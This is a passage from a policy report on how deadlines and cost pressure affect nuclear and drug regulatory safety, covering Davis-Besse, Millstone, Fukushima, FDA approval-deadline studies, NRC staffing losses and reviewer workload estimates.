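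Around November 27, a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order, and asked what the company could do to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign an operator to respond to an accident, among other measures. It said it could not get replacement fuel any earlier.

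Between 12 and 16 NRC employees then met for several hours and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or go ahead with the order, three people voted for the order. The manager running the meeting then asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would shoot out, or some other serious event would happen, before February 16. Everyone agreed this was unlikely. The director asked the three dissenters whether they wanted to file a formal disagreement, and they declined. On November 29 he accepted the February date.

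The two votes were on different questions. The draft order was based on the NRC's lack of assurance that the reactor was safe. In the second vote, staff members said whether they expected an accident within about seven weeks, and those who lacked that assurance could still answer no.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on February 16, and its inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through. The cracking was within the range the NRC had predicted. But in March, workers repairing the lid found a cavity about the size of a pineapple. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst, the reactor would have depended on its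 emergency systems to prevent a meltdown. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years.

### Whether cost decided the date

The inspector general concluded that a desire to reduce FirstEnergy's costs had driven the delay "in large part". FirstEnergy had told senior NRC officials what an extra shutdown would cost, and its president had discussed the matter with the director. The director said that the staff should take the "business case" into account when they could do so while maintaining safety. At the time, one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on industry.

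The five commissioners unanimously rejected this conclusion. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, his reply as NRC chairman, Meserve (2003) argued that the staff had allowed the delay only after agreeing that it raised no significant safety concern. He pointed out that the NRC's request had always let owners justify a later date, and that the inspection confirmed the staff's predictions about cracking. Because the staff had not known about the corrosion, he called judging their decision by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

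GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) could not settle the dispute, because the NRC kept no record of the meeting where the staff voted and took a year to write down its reasons. GAO found nothing in the agency's files to support or refute the claim about cost. Cost was clearly a consideration, since NRC staff said so. It is unknown whether the staff would have insisted on a December 31 shutdown if it had cost FirstEnergy nothing.

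Meserve's argument about unanimity is weaker than his argument about hindsight. The unanimous agreement he cited came from the second vote, and he did not mention in his reply that three people had preferred to order a shutdown in the first.

The risk estimate does not help the NRC much either. The staff put the chance of a nozzle failure causing a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that this would damage the core at 1 in 370:

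1/50 × 1/370 = 1 in 18,500 per year

This increase was more than five times the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, above which the NRC would generally refuse to change a license. For the seven weeks alone, the NRC calculated an added risk of 1 in 200,000, although scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000. NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits suggested a maximum added risk of 1 in 2 million. Officials told GAO that the higher risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

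GAO's consultants thought even these estimates were too low because they left out corrosion. They argued that the NRC should have expected corrosion, given French experience and published tests. An internal NRC memo had recognized in 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but concluded that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. This weakens the argument that the corrosion was foreseeable only in hindsight, though less for the people who met in November 2001 to discuss cracks than for the agency as a whole.

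FirstEnergy's concessions may have made little difference. One NRC official called them "window dressing" because a slightly lower temperature would hardly affect cracks in seven weeks. The staff did consider the operator who would respond to an accident important, but they learned after approving the delay that FirstEnergy had planned to give the job to someone with other duties.

Other failures, not the delay, had let the cavity develop, probably over years. An inspection by December 31 would have found it about seven weeks earlier, so the delay prolonged the danger to people near the plant.

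Cost and schedule mattered in those failures too. For over a decade FirstEnergy put off modifications that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of their cost. Workers left some acid deposits on the lid because the restart schedule did not allow time to remove them all. NRC inspectors saw signs of a leak, including air monitors clogged with boric acid, but did not recognize what they meant. The NRC's regional office had no senior engineer assigned to the plant for much of the time between 1997 and 2000. In 1999 the agency also closed the office that studied operating experience, hoping to become more efficient.

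### Millstone and Fukushima

For years, engineers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut moved the entire core of Unit 1 into a storage pool during refueling. The plant's safety analysis was based on moving about a third of the core in a normal refueling and the entire core only as an exception. Moving the entire core, sometimes before the fuel had cooled for the required time, shortened shutdowns, during which the owner, Northeast Utilities, had to buy replacement power. It also put more heat into the pool than the analysis allowed for.

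George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone nuclear plant, challenged its practice of fully unloading the reactor's fuel in the early 1990s and eventually took his complaint to the NRC. The NRC's inspector general found in 1995 that agency staff had known about the practice but had not recognized that it conflicted with the plant's license. The practice caused no accident, but by the spring of 1996 all three Millstone reactors were shut down, and the NRC required the company to show that they complied with their licenses before restarting them. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999. Unit 1 never restarted.

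The company should have shown that a full unloading was safe before making it routine, but it did not, and an employee had to show that the practice was a problem. The NRC seems to have failed mainly through inattention, since the inspector general did not find that it had knowingly accepted less safety to save the company money.

The parliamentary commission on Japan's 2011 Fukushima accident blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It described a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Japan's main nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated it.

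According to the commission, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electric power. The safety agency knew TEPCO had not prepared for this but gave it no specific instructions to do so. TEPCO feared that new requirements would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. TEPCO was also supposed to finish checking the plant against new earthquake guidelines by 2009, but had postponed this to 2016. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant's backup power supplies, and three reactor cores melted.

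In the 1990s, the regulators told plant owners not to worry about a long loss of power. They then asked the owners to help write the justification, and the owners supplied reasons for a conclusion the regulators had already reached.

### Who has to prove what

In several of these cases, the burden of proof moved from the company that wanted to go ahead to the reviewer who wanted to stop it. This can happen without a change in the legal standard. Suppose reviewers are 70 percent confident that a reactor is safe. If they must be 95 percent confident that it is safe before it may run, it stays shut down. If they must instead be 95 percent confident that it is dangerous before they may stop it, it runs, and it keeps running until their confidence in its safety falls to 5 percent.

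Many NRC staff told the inspector general that they were unwilling to act on Davis-Besse without absolute proof of a violation. GAO called this a "Catch-22", because the NRC could not prove that the nozzles leaked without an inspection, and the plant had to shut down to be inspected. In its first 28 years, the NRC ordered only one operating power plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after inspectors learned that control-room staff were sleeping on duty.

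Meserve replied that the inspector general had misunderstood the law. He said the staff needed proof of a leak only for an order based on a license violation, and the draft order was based on a lack of reasonable assurance. He was probably right about the law, but his account also shows that the law did not prevent the staff from acting on their doubts. They also did not need to fear a long court battle, because FirstEnergy's president had told the director before the order went to the commissioners that the company would shut the plant down voluntarily if the NRC's technical staff remained unconvinced. He said a phone call would be enough.

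The choice of date also made the order harder to defend. The staff had picked December 31 to give owners five months to arrange an inspection, not because the danger rose on January 1. When aides to the commissioners asked why the reactor would be less safe in early January, the staff had no good answer. The aides' reasoning could justify almost any short extension, since each additional week adds little risk. It also drew attention away from FirstEnergy's failure to show that the reactor was safe to run.

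Some shift in the burden of proof is reasonable once a plant is operating, because the regulator has already found it safe and a shutdown can be expensive and leave a region short of power. Closing plants on every suspicion would also do harm, but the evidence at Davis-Besse went well beyond suspicion.

Cost pressure can improve safety if not knowing the condition of a part costs the company money. France required extensive nozzle inspections at every refueling, and more frequent ones after any sign of cracking. Owners found it cheaper to replace a suspect reactor lid than to keep inspecting it. FirstEnergy, by contrast, could save money by waiting longer to find out the condition of its nozzles.

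The law requires an applicant to prove that a new reactor is safe. The NRC applied this rule when it denied Oklo's application as incomplete, without having to prove that the reactor was dangerous. A deadline need not shift the burden of proof if the agency is willing to refuse an application that is still incomplete when time runs out. The burden would shift to reviewers if managers treated every refusal as the agency's failure, because a reviewer who wanted more time would then have to show that something was wrong.

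### How much the cases can prove

The cases differ in ways that matter for judging speed mandates.

| Case | What the regulator was deciding | Main pressure | Did the known concern cause the later harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermi 1 | Construction permit | The consortium's schedule; the AEC's role as promoter | No, a part added later did |
| Three Mile Island | Operating license; response to an earlier incident | Volume of licensing | Partly, through a known kind of operator error |
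| Davis-Besse | Date of an inspection | The owner's costs | No, corrosion did the most serious damage |
| Millstone | Whether to question a refueling practice | Cost of long shutdowns | No accident followed |
| Fukushima | Whether to require better protection | Cost, interruptions and lawsuits | Yes |

Only Fukushima closely fits the pattern in which a regulator knows of a danger, gives in to pressure, and the danger then causes a disaster. In the other cases, the link between the pressured decision and an accident is partial or missing. Three of the five cases involved plants that were already running, and Three Mile Island only partly fits that description. The Fermi 1 decision is the most similar to the permits the NRC is now issuing, but it is also one of the hardest to blame for an accident.

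Investigators also chose these cases because something went wrong. NRC officials told GAO that they used the process behind the Davis-Besse decision for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. If owners' costs came up in most of those, we can infer little from a few notorious cases about how often such costs lead to a bad decision. A fair estimate would have to include decisions made under similar pressure that turned out well, and those in which a regulator insisted on a costly shutdown and found no problem. Even among the twelve reactors in 2001, most owners met the NRC's date without an order.

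No law required any of these regulators to decide by a fixed date. The pressure came from companies' schedules and costs, heavy workloads, and agencies' sympathy with the industry. A statutory deadline might add to this pressure, but it might also reduce a company's influence by making the timetable public and the same for everyone. Drug regulation, where many decisions have had deadlines, is a better place to test their effect.

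The inquiries can still show someone examining a recent approval what to look for in the record. At Davis-Besse, the staff had a detailed written case for shutting the reactor and almost nothing in writing to explain why they changed their position. An outsider could have noticed this in December 2001, three months before anyone found the hole.

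## What deadlines did to the safety of drug approvals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States, has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since 1992. It has approved enough drugs in that time for researchers to compare those approved just before a deadline with the rest. Reactor licensing has produced too few decisions for such a comparison.

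### Fees in exchange for faster decisions

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limits for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide 90 percent of applications within six months for "priority" drugs, which significantly improve on existing treatments, and within 12 months for all others. After 1997, the 12-month limit became 10 months.

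As with the NRC's deadlines, nothing happens automatically when an FDA deadline passes. No law requires the FDA to decide on time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that missing too many deadlines could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a decision was late, it no longer counted toward the 90 percent, so reviewers had less reason to hurry.

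Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of that decline to the acts.

### Approvals pile up at the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the agency was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. The table gives their results for standard drugs, as multiples of the study's baseline.

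| Month of review | No deadline (before 1993) | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **7.8** |
| 11 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 | **11.7** | 3.8 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak in approvals moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it. The later peak is less distinct because many approvals also came in month 13. Approvals of priority drugs peaked in month 6.

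### Whether last-minute approvals were less safe

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. Fourteen percent of the near-deadline drugs left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3 percent of the others.

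The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The study had put fewer than a third of its drugs in that group, so the two sides evidently disagreed about which approvals to count as last-minute, as well as about individual warnings.

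Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many. He released his data and a corrected analysis. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The correction lowered the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5 to 3.

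Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference. A dispute over a few drugs could therefore change the finding.

In their 2012 study of 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues estimated that approval within two months of the deadline multiplied the odds of a later black box warning by 3.3 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.9. They adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the treatment, the company's experience and other factors. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1.5 to 32.

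FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had written to the journal about the 2008 study, challenged the new results with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both problems, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had an interest in defending the agency, and Carpenter had an interest in defending his earlier work.

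In a 2017 study, a separate team, Downing and colleagues, followed 222 new treatments for a median of 11.7 years, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Treatments approved near the deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other treatments, with a 95 percent range of 1.2 to 3.1. Almost half of those events were safety communications, which are milder than a withdrawal or a black box warning. The result supports a link, but a weaker one than Carpenter and his co-authors found.

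Even if the link is real, rushed reviewing may not be the cause. Reviewers may spend all the available time on the drugs that worry them most, so those drugs would be approved near the deadline and cause more trouble later. The statistical adjustments account for a drug's novelty but not for a reviewer's private doubts. But some of the most worrying drugs must have missed their deadlines, which would put them in the comparison group and make the last-minute approvals look better.

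Schick, Miller, Nardinelli and colleagues (2017) later examined, in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings*, whether anything in the review record could have predicted the problems. They found few predictors apart from priority status and a boxed warning at approval, and concluded that reviewers might be unable to avoid such problems with the data they have. If so, another month of review would not help. But the study tested only information that is easy to quantify, and a reviewer with more time might ask for new information.

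Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs in the final weeks, when the FDA writes the label and decides whether to consult outside experts. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they sometimes had to rush labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Among the drugs reviewed under deadlines, those approved at the last minute seem to have gone before a committee less often than the rest, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

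### Rushing without a formal deadline

People also rush to meet dates that nobody has imposed. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved far more drugs in December than in any other month, though they had no annual quota to fill. In the United States and Europe, where the researchers had safety data, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs.

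Cohen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a rushed review from the risk of the drug itself. They used American application dates to identify the drugs due a decision in December under the FDA's schedule. Those drugs had no more adverse effects than others, which suggests that companies were not timing their riskiest applications for the holidays. The December drugs were also no more novel than the rest. More reports of adverse effects followed December approvals in years when regulators had left a larger share of their approvals until that month.

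They estimate that rushed December reviews cost at least 1,400 lives a year in the United States and the European Union:

77 drugs × 1,200 reports each × 20% extra × 7.6% involving a death = about 1,400

This calculation assumes that the drug caused the death in every extra report. Doctors and companies file these reports when they suspect a drug caused harm, so some of the deaths had other causes, but many adverse effects also go unreported. The 20 percent increase is better evidence than the death toll.

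### Faster review as a whole

Studies that compare drugs from before and after the 1992 law mostly find less evidence of harm. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn did not change. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant change in the rate of black box warnings. Nardinelli also co-authored that study.

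These results are compatible with a deadline effect. At face value, the corrected 2008 figures imply about nine extra drugs with severe problems in 13 years (10 percent of 88). A comparison of whole periods could easily miss a number that small, especially if the additional reviewers made other approvals safer.

In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied individual drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and found more serious adverse reactions among those reviewed faster. She adjusted for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, how novel it was and how ill its patients were. Once she accounted for review speed, the fee program had little connection with adverse reactions. Her results suggest that faster reviews reduce safety even when no deadline is near, but not that companies' money made the FDA lenient.

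Patients also gain when a useful drug arrives sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the fee program saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated a loss of at most 56,000 years, assuming that the program caused every later withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Those assumptions raise the estimated loss, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with a late warning or a poor label. The gains are also indirect estimates, converted into years of life from economic benefits calculated from sales.

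The program was probably worthwhile overall. But Philipson and colleagues evaluated deadlines and extra money together, so their result doesn't show that deadlines alone would have been worthwhile.

### Paying for speed and ordering it

The FDA had begun adding staff about five years before the 1992 law, according to HealthDay. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) could therefore study the effect of staffing over a longer period, using 843 applications from 1977 to 2000. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional employees. The amount of money for staff seemed to affect review times much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies.

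More staff and a deadline can both lower the average review time, but they affect difficult cases differently. Suppose five applications need between 8 and 16 months for a full review, and the two hardest need more than 12. A 12-month deadline cuts short only those two. Hiring 25 percent more reviewers makes every review take a fifth less time, if the work can be split evenly among them.

| Months needed for a full review | 12-month deadline only | More staff only | Both |
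| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 14 | 12 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 12 | 12.8 | 12 |
| Average | 10.8 | 9.6 | 9.4 |

In this example, hiring saves twice as much time as the deadline does, without leaving any review incomplete. The deadline alone removes six months of checking from the two applications that need it most, but with more staff it removes less than one month. Real reviews are harder to split among staff, since some steps depend on one specialist or on an answer from the company.

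### What applies to reactors

Reactor approvals probably also bunch around deadlines, because bunching depends on how people respond to a date rather than on what they are reviewing. Cohen and colleagues cite similar surges in sales, patent approvals, court decisions and federal spending. Readers could not tell from an average review time of 18 months whether staff examined a late design change for months or for a few days. A deadline could reduce the time staff spend on an issue like NuScale's boron problem, which was still unresolved in the last summer of the design's review.

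The drug statistics can't be used to estimate the added risk, and there are too few reactors to repeat the studies on them. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 5 and 15 percent, a researcher would need about 140 decisions in each group. The total of 280 is roughly twice the number of commercial reactors the country has completed. Drug problems also come to light fairly quickly. In the study by Downing and colleagues, about a third of the treatments had a safety event, and the median time to the first one was 4.2 years.

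The FDA can also correct many mistakes without withdrawing the drug. Of the 123 safety events in that study, only three were withdrawals, and the rest were warnings or other communications. The agency sometimes approves a drug early, expecting to learn more from its use. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such cancer drugs. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, but only two left the market for safety reasons.

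The NRC can order changes to a reactor or shut it down, but it can't fix a badly designed cooling system by adding a warning. After it issues a construction permit, it has a second chance to find a flaw before the plant runs, though fixing the flaw at that stage is expensive.

The FDA can meet its deadline by temporarily rejecting an application. It approves only about 60 percent of the new drug applications it receives, and a rejection just before the deadline often simply returns the work to the company. The NRC can do the same, as it did with Oklo, but the clause on diligent applicants in Executive Order 14300 makes temporary rejections harder.

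Funding is the most important difference between the FDA and the NRC for anyone who cites the FDA as proof that deadlines work. Drug companies' fees paid for more FDA reviewers. The NRC's new caps limit what it can charge, and its deadlines came while it was losing about a sixth of its staff. The NRC therefore has deadlines, which cause decisions to bunch, without the added reviewers who relieved the FDA's workload.

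As one remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hold approvals from a busy period in a "holding tank" and check them again after the rush. This would suit a small number of reactor decisions, and the NRC could do it for any safety evaluation that changed substantially in its last month. The second check would take a few weeks, and it would help only if the people doing it were free to reopen the finding.

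## Checking whether the NRC has enough qualified reviewers

The NRC was growing until its deadlines tightened. It had 2,686 employees in January 2022 and 2,885 in January 2025, according to its *August Senate EPW Request*, a set of answers to senators from 2025. Over the next 16 months, 510 permanent employees left and 59 joined, its personnel chief, Jennifer Golder, told the commissioners at the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). The net loss of 451 people, about 16 percent, was more than twice the number the agency had added in the previous three years. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report on the agency's workforce, puts the net loss from July 2024 to June 2026 at about 500.

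About 7 percent of NRC employees leave in a typical year, and the rate reached 10 percent in only four or five of the past 20 years. The 510 departures work out to about 14 percent a year.

Most of these people left voluntarily, and two-thirds of them retired. At the NRC, 112 employees joined the Trump administration's deferred resignation program, which let federal employees stop work and draw pay for some months before leaving. Executive Order 14300 had directed the agency to cut staff, with a possible exception for new-reactor licensing, but the NRC told the senators that it planned no layoffs. In exit surveys, departing employees most often cited telework rules, stress and pay.

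Voluntary departures give managers less control than layoffs do over which skills the agency keeps. The NRC made every employee eligible for deferred resignation, including those in critical positions.

### Which skills left

The NRC gave the senators the job titles of the 112 people who took deferred resignation. The table groups them by office.

| Part of the NRC | People | Among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
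| Regional offices, which inspect reactors | 35 | Eight inspectors stationed at plants, seven of them senior |
| Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which reviews reactor applications | 24 | Six project managers, three civil or geotechnical engineers, one risk analyst |
| Materials safety | 17 | Eight project managers, a groundwater hydrologist, a risk analyst |
| Research | 10 | Two reactor systems engineers, one for advanced reactors; two structural or geotechnical specialists |
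| All other offices | 26 | The general counsel, five senior computer specialists |

The agency lost six civil, structural or geotechnical specialists this way, including one in the materials office. People with those skills judge questions like the one John Ma raised about earthquakes and NuScale's reactor building. But the list covers only about a fifth of the departures, and job titles do not show how many colleagues could do the same work.

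Golder said that many of those who left were long-serving staff "with deep knowledge", and that the loss of senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum". The high share of retirements makes this plausible, but she gave no average for the years of experience lost.

The NRC has had trouble keeping track of its staff's skills. Golder said that two years before the briefing, the agency could not identify everyone on its staff who had completed a given technical qualification. It has since combined the records of more than 80 qualification programs. It is also building a planning tool to compare its staff's skills with the work it expects, but GAO found that the agency had delayed the tool several times and now expected to finish it in the last quarter of 2026. Mike King, the NRC's top staff official, said at the briefing that the agency had done no detailed succession planning for about 18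 months. The NRC therefore offered its staff the chance to leave before it had a clear idea of which skills it would lack.

### How many people ten reviews would need

A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Past combined licenses took an average of 89,261 staff hours. Assume that a reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on applications, after leave, training and other duties:

89,261 ÷ 1,500 = about 60 person-years

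60 ÷ 1.5 years = 40 people for 18 months

Ten such reviews at once would need about 400 people, a sixth of the NRC's roughly 2,400 remaining staff. The table shows how the number of people needed changes with the length and difficulty of the review.

| Review | Staff hours | People for one | People for ten at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average combined license, 18 months | 89,261 | 40 | 397 |
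| The same with 15% fewer hours | 75,872 | 34 | 337 |
| The same with 40% fewer hours | 53,557 | 24 | 238 |
| Least laborious past combined license, 18 months | 44,269 | 20 | 197 |
| Most laborious past combined license, 18 months | 178,160 | 79 | 792 |
| Average combined license, 42 months | 89,261 | 17 | 170 |

Most of these figures come from large reactors, and a small or repeated design should need less work. A 15 percent reduction in work, the NRC's target for new reviews, would free about 60 people across the ten. It would almost exactly offset a 16 percent loss of staff, if the loss fell evenly on every kind of work. The agency could then review about as many applications as before but would have no spare capacity for the increase it expects.

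The 40 percent row is more speculative. The NRC (2026) reported saving that much on the environmental review of a factory for TRISO fuel, which some advanced reactors use. The lower figure would apply only if the NRC made similar savings in the safety review of a reactor, where most of the technical work is done.

Shortening a review from 42 months to 18 more than doubles the number of people it occupies at any one time, if the total work stays the same. The NRC would not need a larger workforce if applications arrived steadily. With four applications a year, it would have 14 under review at once on the old schedule and six on the new one, and would need about 240 people either way. The shorter schedule is harder to staff when applications arrive together, because managers have less time to spread the work out or wait for a particular expert.

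Many of the 451 people who left the NRC did jobs other than reviewing reactor applications, so they could not all have staffed the ten reviews. If the office that reviews those applications accounted for the same share of all departures as it did of the deferred resignations, it lost about 110 people. That many people could staff nearly three average reviews at once, but some of them worked on reactors that were already running.

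Staffing totals can also hide a shortage of one skill. Suppose each review needs 3,000 hours from structural engineers, or 1.3 people for 18 months, and the NRC has eight such engineers. They can handle six reviews at once. If two of them leave, the other six can handle only four, however many project managers the agency has. Cutting the engineering hours each review needs by 15 percent would raise that limit to five. If another application arrives when the engineers are at their limit, a manager can delay it, give it to someone less qualified or have the engineers spend less time on each review. The NRC's schedule figures would show the delay but not the other two choices.

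### Doing more with fewer people

At a Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works budget hearing in May 2026, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh acknowledged above-average attrition but said the agency was still delivering because it was "working smarter, not harder" (*Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the committee's Republican chair, expected the NRC to finish its growing licensing work faster and with fewer staff. She pointed to a recent license renewal that took nearly half the time and cost that had been normal two years earlier.

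Those results show that the agency kept functioning, which counts against the most alarming predictions. But a license renewal is weak evidence about reviews of unfamiliar reactors, and recent results also reflect work by people who have since left. For example, the staff finished TerraPower's safety evaluation in December 2025, and most of those who took deferred resignation left the payroll around the end of that month.

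Commissioner Bradley Crowell gave the senators a more pessimistic account, saying that the departures included "a number of senior executives and subject matter experts" and calling the trend "an unsustainable dynamic", according to the news site FedScoop. Two months earlier, he and Commissioner David Wright had said the NRC was "ready for the moment", according to *Staffing called pivotal in achieving NRC mission, commissioners say* (Rorie, 2026). Crowell could reasonably have meant both, since an agency may handle this year's applications while losing the staff it needs for next year's. Commissioner Matthew Marzano said at the May staffing briefing that the workforce was at its smallest in well over a decade while the workload had never been higher.

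Part of that work comes from the same order that set the deadlines. According to a letter to Nieh that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September 2026, the NRC's revisions under the order include 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The letter asked how many staff hours each rulemaking would take. Capito expects the revisions to save money eventually but conceded that they need more resources in the near term. Writing a sound rule on accident analysis, for example, takes people who understand the subject, who are some of the scarcest staff and are also needed for reviews.

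The proposed budget for fiscal 2027 would cut another 196 full-time positions, or 7 percent. Going by those figures, it would still pay for about 2,600 positions, more than the NRC seems to have filled. The cut would therefore mostly remove vacancies, but it would also limit how far the agency could rebuild its staff.

### Hiring and training replacements

The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC three powers to compete for staff: direct hiring without the usual procedure, more flexible pay, and bonuses for hiring and performance. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had used only the bonus power, paying $335,000 to 18 people, or about $18,600 each. The NRC had told the senators in 2025 that it had made 27 direct hires since October 2024. Both statements can be true if the agency used an older direct-hire power for those 27.

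NRC officials said they had held back partly because of a reorganization and partly because they wanted the planning tool first. A federal hiring freeze also covered most NRC jobs until January 2026. It makes sense to find out which skills are missing before spending money on them, but each delay to the tool also delayed the hiring. GAO criticized the agency for having no measure of whether the new powers helped, and had made much the same complaint in 2023 about the NRC's earlier recruitment and retention incentives.

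Better pay would address only one of the three main reasons people gave for leaving. King said legal pay limits were already restricting retention payments for some senior staff. Allowing more telework would cost the agency little and might keep some experts, but the NRC tightened its telework rules in 2025 to carry out the administration's return-to-office policy.

Hiring and training new employees also takes time. The NRC takes an average of 100 days to bring in someone from outside the agency, down from 130 before the freeze. It also reports a figure of 53 days, but that covers only the period up to the job offer. Its main program for recent graduates then lasts 18 months, with three months of classes followed by three five-month apprenticeships. At the average hiring speed, a graduate would finish the program about 21 months after the NRC advertised the job. If an application were docketed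 on the day of the advertisement, its safety evaluation would be due three months before the graduate finished.

In practice the program is slower, because the NRC recruits in the fall for a class that starts the following summer. The 2026 class was to be the largest so far, with 30 apprentices finishing around January 2028. At the usual attrition rate, an agency of 2,400 loses about 170 people a year, so a class of 30 would replace fewer than one in five of them. Apprentices also take up the time of experienced reviewers, who are already in short supply.

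Hiring experienced engineers is quicker, but reactor companies want the same people. The fastest remedy may be to bring back some of the roughly 340 employees who retired, since they already know the rules and the work. The NRC has begun doing this on a small scale. Golder said that, as of late April 2026, 56 more people were due to start, including returning employees and the new apprentices.

### Contractors and national laboratories

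Contractors already do part of the reviewing, and they added about $5 million to the cost of an average combined license. At the NRC's full hourly rate, that would pay for about 15,000 staff hours, or 10 person-years. A 16 percent staff cut would remove roughly the same amount of labor from the review, so doubling the use of contractors could fill the gap if enough suitable people were available.

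The NRC may not have enough qualified reviewers for a new type of reactor. Many of the engineers who understand molten salt or liquid metal cooling work for the companies developing those reactors, or for the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which help develop and test them. An engineer who tested a company's fuel should not then review it. The department also has a stake in some designs it helped pay for, such as NuScale's. The NRC can exclude reviewers with direct conflicts of interest, but this shrinks an already small pool.

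Contractors cannot take over the final judgment either. NRC staff have to decide what to ask, understand the answers and sign the safety evaluation. If the agency's last expert on a subject has left, its managers may be unable to tell good outside analysis from bad. The fee cap also includes contract costs, so sending work outside does not get around it.

### AI tools

The NRC has begun to use artificial intelligence in its reviews, and Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, credited the technology with shortening them (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The agency was still testing how far automated tools could improve its work.

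An AI tool can shorten a review by months without saving much staff time. A tool that finds an old safety evaluation in seconds might end a week of waiting but save the reviewer only an hour of work, and only that hour can go to another application. Suppose searching and drafting take up 40 percent of a reviewer's time and an AI tool halves that, for a gross saving of 20 percent. If checking the tool's output uses up a quarter of the time saved, the net saving is 15 percent, or six of the 40 people on an average combined license. Skipping the checks would free two more people but let the tool's mistakes into the safety evaluation.

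AI could also make a review more thorough if used well. A language model could compare each new version of an application with the last and flag changes within hours. These could include changes like those in NuScale's claims about its steam generators, which the staff caught late. An engineer would still have to decide whether a change mattered, but could do so while there was time to ask for tests.

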